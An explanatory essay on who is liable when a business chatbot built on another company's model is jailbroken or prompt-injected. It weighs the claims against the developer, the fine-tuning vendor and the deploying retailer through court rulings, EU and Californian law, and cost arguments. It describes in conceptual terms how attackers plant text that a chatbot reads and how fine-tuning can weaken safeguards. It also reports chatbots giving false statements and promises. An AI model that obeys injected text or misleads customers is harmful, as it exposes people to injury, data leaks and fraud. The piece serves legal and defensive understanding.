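# Who is responsible when a business's chatbot is jailbroken

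## The companies behind a chatbot and what a jailbreak is

A business chatbot is a program on a company's website or app that answers customers in ordinary language. Many chatbots also look up orders, change bookings or pay refunds. A large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, produces the chatbot's answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so few businesses train their own model. Most use another company's, sometimes through a vendor that has adapted it.

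Training, filters, permissions and monitoring keep chatbots within their limits, but people sometimes get past these safeguards. When that happens on a company's customer-service page and someone gets hurt or loses money, several companies have contributed to the result, along with the person who got past the safeguards. Law, economics and commercial contracts all bear on how to divide the loss and the blame among them, but they don't all lead to the same answer.

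### From training to the customer

Take an invented retailer that sells household and garden goods online and wants a chatbot for customer support.

The first company involved is the model developer, which trains a general-purpose language model and supplies it to others. It collects and cleans text, then pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. In post-training, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, often using people's ratings, and trains the model to refuse known attacks. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes largely from this stage. The developer can then keep the model on its own servers and offer an API, an interface through which other companies' software sends text in and gets text back. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, the learned numbers that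 determine the model's output, for anyone to download.

A support-software vendor fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset, such as old support conversations, so that it handles returns and delivery questions well. A company that changes a supplied model's internal parameters like this is called a modifier. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses a wider term, "downstream developer", which also covers companies that only build software around a model. There are many downstream developers, partly because fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modifications, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by late that year.

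The retailer customizes the model without changing its parameters. It writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives with every customer's message, such as to be polite, discuss only the retailer's products, and never reveal another customer's details. It also connects the chatbot to the customer database and gives it tools, which are software the model can run, such as a program that issues refunds. The retailer then opens the chatbot to the public under its own name, which makes it the deploying business.

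The chatbot that customers use is an AI system, which Bengio and colleagues define as one or more models together with the interface, filters and connections around them. For example, ChatGPT is a system, while GPT-5 is a model. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that a company offering a chatbot under its own brand is the provider of an AI system, while the underlying model has its own provider.

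Each company sees, tests and changes something different:

| Company | Can see | Can test | Can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Its training data, its safety tests, the attacks it knows of; use of the model, if it runs the model on its own servers | The model by itself | The model's training; filters on its own service |
| Support-software vendor (modifier) | Its own fine-tuning data; usually little about the original training | The model before and after fine-tuning | The parameters, as far as its access allows; its own filters |
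| Retailer (deploying business) | Its customers' conversations, its system prompt, its data and tools | The finished chatbot, from outside | The prompt, what the chatbot can reach, whether to run it at all |

The gaps in this table cause most of the trouble. Developers know what safety problems came up in development and how the model did in internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that they leave much of this undisclosed. A retailer may have to attack its own chatbot to find out whether its model has a certain weakness.

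The vendor can damage the model's safeguards without noticing. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets damaged them. If the vendor works through an API, it may also lack the access to repair the damage. A vendor that has downloaded the weights can do more, but then the developer has less oversight of what happens to the model. The developer also can't predict every change or use, and its staff may not know that this retailer connected a refund tool.

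### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and ordinary faults

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Bengio and colleagues define the term a little more narrowly, as prompts designed to bypass safeguards and make a system produce harmful content. The wider definition fits businesses better, because a chatbot that reveals a stranger's address or pays a false refund has also done something its safeguards should prevent, whether or not the text looks harmful.

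Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to how developers build these applications. They put their own instructions and untrusted text in a single prompt, then rely on the answer as though the model had kept the two apart. The untrusted text may come from the person typing or, in indirect prompt injection, from material that the model reads for someone else, such as an e-mail or a product review.

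The two terms overlap, since someone who types a message that makes the chatbot disregard the retailer's safety rules has done both. Liability depends on where the text came from. The user is the wrongdoer in a direct attack, but in an indirect one the user may be an ordinary customer who did nothing unusual, and may also be the person who is harmed.

Language models sometimes present false information as fact, which is called hallucination. This differs from a jailbreak because no one has attacked the chatbot and no safeguard has failed. For example, a chatbot might tell a customer that she has 60 days to return a lamp when she has 30.

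Programmers can usually remove a conventional software bug, but David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C compares it with SQL injection, a flaw nearly thirty years old in which a website's database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can write the query so that the database never reads the visitor's text that way, and the flaw is now rare on websites, though that took a decade of break-ins. A language model has no equivalent fix because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and all it does is predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The advice is therefore to limit the damage by assuming that an attacker who gets through can do whatever the chatbot's tools can do, and choosing the tools accordingly.

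Safeguards against jailbreaks have improved but are still not reliable. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that the success rate of attacks had been falling but remained relatively high. One crowd-sourcing project had collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Attackers look for new methods as developers train their models to resist the known ones.

It is hard to call a company careless for failing to prevent every jailbreak when nobody can. But a company that knows its safeguards will sometimes fail has less excuse for giving the chatbot unrestricted access to a customer database.

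Many products are built on a small number of models, so a flaw in one model can appear at once in every product that uses it. A flaw that was already in the model when the retailer received it is an inherited weakness. The most contested question is probably whether the retailer should be held responsible for such a weakness.

### One jailbreak, three losses

Suppose an attacker gets the retailer's chatbot past its safeguards, partly by planting text in material it reads. A customer who asks how to light a patio heater receives dangerous directions, follows them and is burned. The attacker obtains another customer's name, address and order history. Money also goes missing, because the chatbot either pays refunds the retailer did not owe or sends a customer to a payment page the attacker controls. At first, nobody knows whether the weakness came from the original model, the vendor's fine-tuning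 or the retailer's set-up.

These losses lead to different claims. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Council of the European Union, 2024), individuals, but not companies, can claim for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The burned customer's injury is covered. A data leak isn't, because the leaked data still exists, and the directive leaves compensation for leaks to data protection law. The directive also doesn't cover pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury or damage to property.

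American law draws a similar but looser line. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) notes that courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss. So the customer with burns has the widest choice of claims, while the retailer that paid false refunds will mostly have to rely on its contracts.

The attacker and the injured customer are different people here. If a customer jailbreaks the chatbot himself and is harmed by following its answer, his own fault can reduce or defeat his claim under the directive.

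### What "responsible" can mean

People use the word "responsible" in at least three senses. A company may owe compensation to a victim. It may owe duties to a regulator, such as keeping documentation or securing personal data, and face a fine for neglecting them even if no one was hurt. Or it may have made promises to another company in the chain, for instance that it would test the model before delivery. These responsibilities can fall on different companies. The retailer could have to pay the burned customer in full, while the vendor has broken its contract with the retailer and the developer faces action from a regulator. A contract between companies can't take away what an injured person may claim under the EU directive, although it can affect which company ultimately bears the cost.

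Claims for compensation usually rest on negligence or strict product liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, a claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the claimant an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

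The argument in such a case is about the retailer's conduct, including whether it tested the chatbot and whether it needed to connect all that data. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* points out that the duty of reasonable care covers both developers and deployers of AI. Judging whether a company met that duty means weighing the foreseeable risks and the gravity of the harm against the burden of precautions. According to Lawfare, courts also treat failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. That could matter a good deal for chatbots, because nobody can promise that their safeguards will hold.

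Under strict product liability, a maker can lose even if it took every sensible precaution. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. One justification courts give is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than an individual consumer. The EU directive treats software as a product and, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

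Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A component is a part that one company supplies and another builds into its product. Someone hurt by a defective component can claim against both its maker and the maker of the finished product. In the example, the model would be the component and the chatbot the product. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market.

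When several companies are jointly and severally liable, the customer can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Suppose the burned customer's loss is €90,000 and a court finds the retailer, the vendor and the developer all liable on this basis. She will probably choose to collect from the retailer, because she knows its name. The retailer then has recourse, the right to recover a share from the others. With equal shares, it ultimately pays €30,000, or more if the vendor has gone bankrupt.

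Under the rule, the company that paid the victim, rather than the victim, has to find out whose weakness the attacker used. The directive provides for both joint liability and recourse, but leaves the details of recourse to national law.

### Few rulings, several answers

Few courts, if any, have ruled on a jailbroken chatbot built on another company's model. The closest rulings are about chatbots that made wrong statements without being attacked. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) discusses two of these, one German and one Canadian. Both held a business responsible for what its own chatbot had told consumers and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, though the German court allowed an appeal. As of June 2026, no American court appeared to have decided a similar case.

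Much of the American litigation is against AI companies over their own chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes a ruling that let product liability claims against Character Technologies go forward by treating its language model as a product. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers another lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety. In both cases, the company that ran the chatbot had also built the model, so the division of responsibility between a developer and a separate business that deploys its model remains largely untested.

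There is little case law, so the debate is mostly about what the rule should be. Some would hold the deploying business responsible, because it chose to offer the chatbot and decided what data and tools to connect. Others would hold the model developer responsible, because only the developer can repair a flaw in the model's original training, and one repair protects every business that uses the model. There is also a case for holding the modifier responsible, since its fine-tuning may have undone safeguards that worked before. Some would hold every company in the chain responsible, because a victim can't be expected to find out which one failed, and the companies can divide the responsibility among themselves. Others think the attacker alone should be responsible, because the attacker meant to do wrong and the companies are also victims.

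## The case for holding the deploying business responsible

This view starts from decisions that only the deploying business makes. A language model by itself can't pay a refund or look up an address. The retailer gave its chatbot those powers to spend less on support staff or to sell more, so it profits when the conversations go well. The customer with burns dealt with the retailer and has probably never heard of the vendor or the developer.

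The retailer also decides how much damage a successful attack can do. If its refund program accepts any amount up to €2,000 on any order, someone who gets past the safeguards can take €2,000 at a time. If the retailer instead limits automatic refunds to €50, pays them only to the card that bought the goods and sends larger requests to an employee, the same jailbreak earns the attacker very little. A chatbot that can open only the logged-in customer's record can't reveal a stranger's address, even if it is jailbroken. The retailer can set these limits without knowing how the model works internally, and they still hold if an attacker finds a previously unknown weakness.

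Economists who study liability often favour assigning a loss to the least-cost avoider, the company that could have prevented it most cheaply. For the false refunds and the leaked address, that is probably the retailer. The burn is harder to assign, because the chatbot needs no tool or database to give dangerous directions for a patio heater. The retailer can filter the chatbot's answers or refer every question about gas and flames to the printed manual, but filters miss some dangerous answers, and the retailer may not anticipate every dangerous topic.

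### Safety depends on the setting

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety from the model alone. Its main example is phishing. The e-mail itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline, while the harm is in the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model could refuse to write phishing e-mails only by refusing to write e-mails at all, so most of the defences have to be elsewhere, for example in e-mail scanners.

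The same reasoning applies to the retailer. An €80 refund is correct for one customer and fraud for another, and the model can't distinguish the two without information from the retailer's systems. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in the setting where people will use it, which for a self-driving car means particular road layouts, speed limits and weather.

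But the essay supports only part of the case against the retailer. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse that breaks no safeguard. They think their argument applies "less strongly" to prompt injection, and they describe jailbreaks as potentially fixable. They also don't conclude that the deploying business should pay. They call responsibility for misuse "extremely messy" and think that developers should, morally, bear some of the cost. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that working out which takes skill. That seems right for a chatbot, because training can make a model less likely to give dangerous directions about gas but can't set a refund limit.

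One reader, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, worried that its thesis would make any business that deploys a bought model negligent. The reader argued that if every application has its own safety requirements, no off-the-shelf model meets them, and building a suitable one would cost about $100 million per application. Negligence would follow only if safety had to come from the model, but the €50 refund limit works with any model.

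### The chatbot as the company's agent

A simpler argument needs no theory of AI safety. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them as such. A company is liable for the errors of people it hires to write its summaries, and it has to honor a contract that an employee signs in its name. If using software freed the company from these obligations, the company would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software.

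The comparison between a chatbot and a shop assistant works quite well for jailbreaks. When a swindler talks an assistant into refunding a purchase that never happened, the shop takes the loss. If someone tricks the assistant into giving away a customer's address, the shop will get little sympathy. And if the shop knew its assistants believed almost any story, people would expect it to keep them away from the safe.

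A 2026 forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves, whether or not they were careless. It argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm is liable for all of it, because that party then spends money on prevention instead of on paperwork to show it was blameless. One commenter adds that negligence law can discourage a company from looking for problems. If a retailer tests its chatbot and finds a weakness, a claimant can use the record of that test against it. If the retailer were liable regardless, the record would not add to its liability.

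The proposal doesn't clearly target the retailer, however. The post uses "deploying" a model to mean running it. A retailer that runs downloaded weights on its own servers would therefore be liable, but if it buys access through an API, most of the liability would stay with the developer. Other commenters object to the proposal's use of criminal law. One compares the AI to a dog that bites someone, and argues that the owner should pay for the victim's stitches but the law shouldn't treat the owner as the biter. Another points out that the law doesn't generally impose strict liability for machines that malfunction. Requiring a company to compensate victims is easier to defend than convicting it of a crime, and the retailer's customers need compensation.

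### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a business chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that said the airline did not accept requests after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

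Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The first phrase was Rivers's summary of an argument the airline had barely made, though Schneier and Sanders, among others, present it as the airline's own words.

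Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline had not explained why customers should trust one page more than another, or why they should check the chatbot's answer elsewhere. The tickets had cost $1,630.36 by the tribunal's count and should have cost $979.48. Air Canada had to pay the difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02 Canadian dollars.

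The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada is more famous than its legal weight justifies. In a post to an academic mailing list, the law scholar Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially (Hedley 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine National Magazine, suggests that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from a small claims court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and no supplier took part in the case. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt's conversation with it took place about three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model.

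The Air Canada decision also concerned a wrong answer from a chatbot that nobody had attacked. If the customer with burns brought the same claim against the retailer, most of the reasoning would still apply. The retailer owes its customers care, the directions were wrong, and a customer who knows nothing of an attack can reasonably rely on them. Carelessness would be harder to show. Air Canada offered no evidence of the care it had taken, while a retailer could produce its test results and filters and argue that a criminal had got past them. A person who jailbreaks the chatbot into promising a free lamp would fail before the question of carelessness arose, because it isn't reasonable to rely on a promise you obtained by a trick. The decision is of little direct help with the leaked address or the stolen refunds, because those losses don't come from a customer trusting a false statement.

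### Later rulings

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, examined the technology in more detail in a judgment of 12 May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association that published the judgment, had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. Aesthetify's two managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When a user asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the company's chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. Neither had the qualification. In later answers, the chatbot gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists.

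The company raised defences that a business with a jailbroken chatbot would probably also raise. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that nobody could establish whether the false answer came from the question, the training data, missing safeguards or some combination. An outside firm had built the chatbot, using only accurate texts from the company's own website. The judges rejected these defences. The company had set the limits within which the chatbot worked, and it had shown its control after the complaint by having an instruction and a keyword filter added, which stopped the false answers. It was also responsible for its contractor. The judges refused to treat the chatbot as a third party whose wrongdoing the company had merely failed to prevent. They added that the company would have lost even under that more lenient test, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications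 and the fix was easy.

This helps the case for holding the deploying business responsible, since the claimant didn't have to find out which part of the chain had failed. But the reasoning depends on control. *A chatbot gone astray*, an article by the law firm Härting, interprets the ruling as making a business answerable for its chatbot's output as long as it has enough influence over the system. A keyword filter can stop one predictable false answer but not every jailbreak, because an attacker can rephrase. The closest the judges came to addressing a jailbreak was when they expressly left open whether the result would be different if a user had provoked the wrong answer with a slanted question.

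The association also asked for less than an injured customer would. It sought an order to stop, backed by a fine of up to €250,000 per future breach, and €260 for its warning letter. The claim was under unfair competition law, and a court deciding on compensation for an injury might well examine fault more closely. In Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), Marian Klingebiel of the law firm UNVERZAGT writes that the principle may extend to data protection, consumer law and other areas. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

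Courts have disagreed about liability for other AI output. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that on 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. A summary had linked two publishers to fraud. In early June a Berlin court took the opposite view, though in a different context. It treated the summaries as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited liability, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. Google both built and deployed the model, so neither ruling helps to divide a loss between a developer and a separate deploying business.

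A Chinese ruling shows more clearly that deployment does not always bring liability. A user named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, its answer included a promise of compensation and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued and lost. According to the news outlet Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI can't make a binding declaration by itself and that the developer had not authorised it to make one for the company. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* describes the approach as fault-based, strict about illegal content and more forgiving about accuracy. Here too, the same company had developed and run the system. The January 2026 judgment is final.

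### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, which covers the developer, the vendor and the retailer. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, uses Air Canada as its example and acknowledges that no defendant is known to have won with such a defence. The legislature acted in advance, partly because machine learning makes the usual legal tests harder to apply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains that courts ask what a defendant could foresee, and AI systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresaw.

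Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system, including evidence that another company was to blame. The final text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, addresses most of that concern by allowing a defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of anyone else.

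After a jailbreak, the retailer in California can't blame the chatbot, but it can blame the attacker, the vendor or the developer. It can also argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. This argument is generally weak, because security agencies have publicly warned that these attacks work. It might be stronger if the attack exploited an unusual flaw that the developer knew about but didn't disclose.

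### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires little of an ordinary customer-service chatbot, so it is a weak source for a duty to prevent jailbreaks. The retailer, as the provider of an AI system, mainly has a duty of transparency. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required it to design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. A related rule requires AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Companies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

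Article 15 addresses the problem much more directly. It requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to make a model fail. But it covers only high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring or access to essential services. A chatbot that interviews job applicants could fall under it, while one that handles product returns normally wouldn't.

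Even the high-risk rules are not yet in force. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. White & Case attributes the delay partly to unfinished technical standards and guidelines.

The Omnibus did add one relevant prohibition, which bans using AI to make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. White & Case advises businesses whose systems can produce such content to review their technical safeguards. A company whose chatbot generates pictures therefore has a reason under the AI Act to worry about jailbreaks, but the retailer's text chatbot is unlikely to be affected.

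The developer has separate duties to document the model for the companies that build on it. CMS advises those companies to record how they integrated the model and to mitigate its limitations. But the retailer could meet every current AI Act duty for an ordinary chatbot while doing almost nothing to prevent a jailbreak. Meeting those duties wouldn't decide a negligence claim, because a court can expect more care than regulators require.

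### The leaked address

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places the main duties on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use personal data. For customer records, that is the retailer. A vendor or developer that handles the data only on the retailer's behalf is a processor and has narrower duties. The retailer may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

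Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to secure personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. A regulator can fine a company that breaches it up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 82 lets people claim compensation for damage, including distress, caused by an infringement. A controller involved in the processing is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

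In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied these articles to a hack of Bulgaria's tax authority that exposed the data of millions of people. It held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove security was inadequate. But the controller has to prove its security was appropriate, and it can't avoid liability merely because criminals caused the damage. A well-founded fear that someone will misuse leaked data can also count as damage.

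The retailer would therefore have to explain why its chatbot could open a stranger's record at all. It would struggle to defend a design in which only the system prompt kept customers' records apart, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises businesses to assume that an attacker can do whatever the chatbot's tools allow. Its position would be much better if it had limited the chatbot to the logged-in customer's record and the attacker had used a hidden flaw in the vendor's server. If several companies involved in the same processing are liable, each can be made to pay the full compensation and can then recover the others' shares from them.

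In some cases, the GDPR doesn't apply to the developer at all. A developer that published its weights for download never handles the retailer's customer records, so it is neither controller nor processor for those records. An Article 82 claim over the leak would fail against the developer, even if the attacker had used a flaw in its model.

### A model the business cannot repair

The main objection is that the retailer would be paying for a flaw it could neither see nor fix. A small shop may not have anyone who could test its chatbot, even from outside. If 5,000 retailers use the same model, holding each one responsible leads to 5,000 sets of similar tests, when one repair by the developer would be enough. The developer may also delay the repair if other companies pay for the damage.

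Defenders reply that the retailer doesn't need to understand a model to limit it. Eckert describes the Swiss standard as careful selection, instruction and supervision, much like the standard for employees. In the same article, Klingebiel recommends combining measures such as topic filters, handover to a person, continuous monitoring and spot checks. A retailer that can't make a chatbot safe enough can do without one. Schneier and Sanders accept that some uses of AI may then stop being profitable, and say they are "OK with this outcome". Retailers that have to pay when their chatbots are jailbroken will look for safer models and ask suppliers to share the cost, although a small shop has little power to negotiate.

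This reply works very well for refunds, where a spending limit holds however clever the attack is. It works fairly well for the leaked address. Restricting the chatbot to the logged-in customer's record protects everyone else, but that customer's own data is still at risk if the chatbot reads an attacker's planted text during the conversation and can send information out. The retailer can prevent this too, but doing so makes the chatbot less useful.

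The reply is weaker for the burn. A chatbot that helps people choose and use heaters has to produce text about heaters, and no permission setting separates the safe sentences from the dangerous ones. The retailer could have declined to deploy the chatbot, but that alone doesn't make deploying it careless, just as selling the heater wasn't careless merely because the retailer could have declined to sell it. Whether the retailer was negligent would depend on what it knew about the model's failures, how it tested the chatbot's answers about dangerous products, and whether sending those questions to a person would have cost much. If it handled all of this sensibly and the attacker used a flaw that only the developer could have found, the injured customer has a weak negligence claim against the retailer.

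## The case for holding the model developer responsible

If the retailer took sensible precautions, the customer who was burned needs someone else to sue. People who would hold the developer responsible think she should be able to claim compensation from the developer, because it designed, trained, tested and sold the model that produced the dangerous directions.

### One repair for thousands of businesses

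Suppose 5,000 businesses run chatbots on the same model, and a weakness inherited from it costs each business an average of €2,000 a year in compensation and stolen money, or €10 million a year in total. The developer could prevent 80 per cent of the loss by retraining the model for €3 million a year. Alternatively, each business could prevent half of its own loss by buying a filter for €1,500 a year.

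If the businesses pay for the harm, nobody acts to reduce it. The filter would cost each business €1,500 and save it only €1,000. Retraining would cost the developer €3 million and save it nothing, because the businesses bear the €10 million loss. If the developer pays for the harm, it will spend €3 million on retraining to avoid €8 million of harm. It will probably raise its prices to recover the retraining costs and the remaining €2 million of harm, which comes to €1,000 per business, half of what each was losing before.

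The businesses could in theory get the same result by paying for the retraining together, but 5,000 companies in different trades are unlikely to organise, and each would prefer that the others paid. Some might switch to a safer model, but developers keep many of their test results private, which makes it hard to tell which models are safer. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also see attacks on many customers, and could use what it learns from an attack on a florist's chatbot to protect a bank's.

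The developer is also more likely to have the money to compensate a victim. A small retailer could go bankrupt after one serious injury, leaving the victim with a judgment she can't collect. But being rich doesn't make a company responsible, and a university group that publishes a model for free may earn nothing from it. Wealth is therefore mainly a reason to include the developer among those liable when there is another ground for holding it responsible.

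The case is also stronger when the developer hosts the model, because it can then fix the model for every customer at once. A developer that has published the weights can release a better version but can't make anyone install it.

### The European dispute over new liability rules

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in October 2026. They want AI companies to be liable for harm caused by their models, as other manufacturers are for their products. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested something similar, but only for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

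Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, wants to revive the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. It would have helped the customer with burns, but it wouldn't have singled out the developer. It covered fault-based claims and mainly aimed to make causation easier to prove. A claimant still had to show that a defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, and that the AI's output had caused the damage. If the breach had probably influenced the output, the court could presume that it had, unless the defendant proved otherwise. For an ordinary chatbot, the presumption applied only if the court thought the link between the breach and the output would be excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence, but only about high-risk systems.

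Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation. The centre-right isn't united on this. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP, among those who see gaps in the law.

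Kokalari's answer doesn't address compensation, because the AI Act provides none for victims. The new Product Liability Directive is a better argument for her side, because it already puts the chatbot under the same law as the phone charger in van Sparrentak's example. A new liability act would matter mainly for losses the directive leaves out, such as the retailer's stolen refunds, and for harm during testing, which van Sparrentak also wants to cover.

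### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered a claim against an alleged supplier in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an order of 21 May 2025. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character A.I. app, which nobody had jailbroken. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which had built both the app and its language model, along with the company's two founders and Google.

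Her claim against Google relied on its history with the founders of Character Technologies. They had been Google engineers working on a language model called LaMDA, which Google declined to release to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in November 2021 to start the company. Google began supplying it with cloud computing in 2023, and in August 2024 Google licensed its model and rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

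Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Google argued that Garcia had not identified any Google component in the app. Judge Anne Conway agreed in part, finding that Google had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that the app used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public.

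But Garcia alleged further that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. Conway contrasted this with an older case, in which a company had designed car seats jointly with the carmaker but had not substantially participated in building them into the cars. Garcia had also alleged that building such a humanlike model into the app made the app defective, so her claim survived.

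The claim survived only a motion to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would make the defendant plausibly liable, so Conway did not find that Google had supplied anything or that the model was defective. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson denied that the company had created any component of the app, while Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the ruling historic. Other claimants filed three more complaints against both companies in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

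The Garcia case never reached trial. ABC 17 News reported that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed a settlement with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four cases in other states. The terms were not available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

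The customer with burns could show more easily than Garcia that the product contained the defendant's technology. Google could dispute this in Garcia's case, but the retailer's chatbot plainly runs on the developer's model. Participation would be harder to show. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Google's ties to Character Technologies were unusual, but a developer that sells the same API access to everyone has probably participated less than the maker of the car seats. The customer would also have to prove that the model itself was defective, and it is disputed whether a successful jailbreak proves that.

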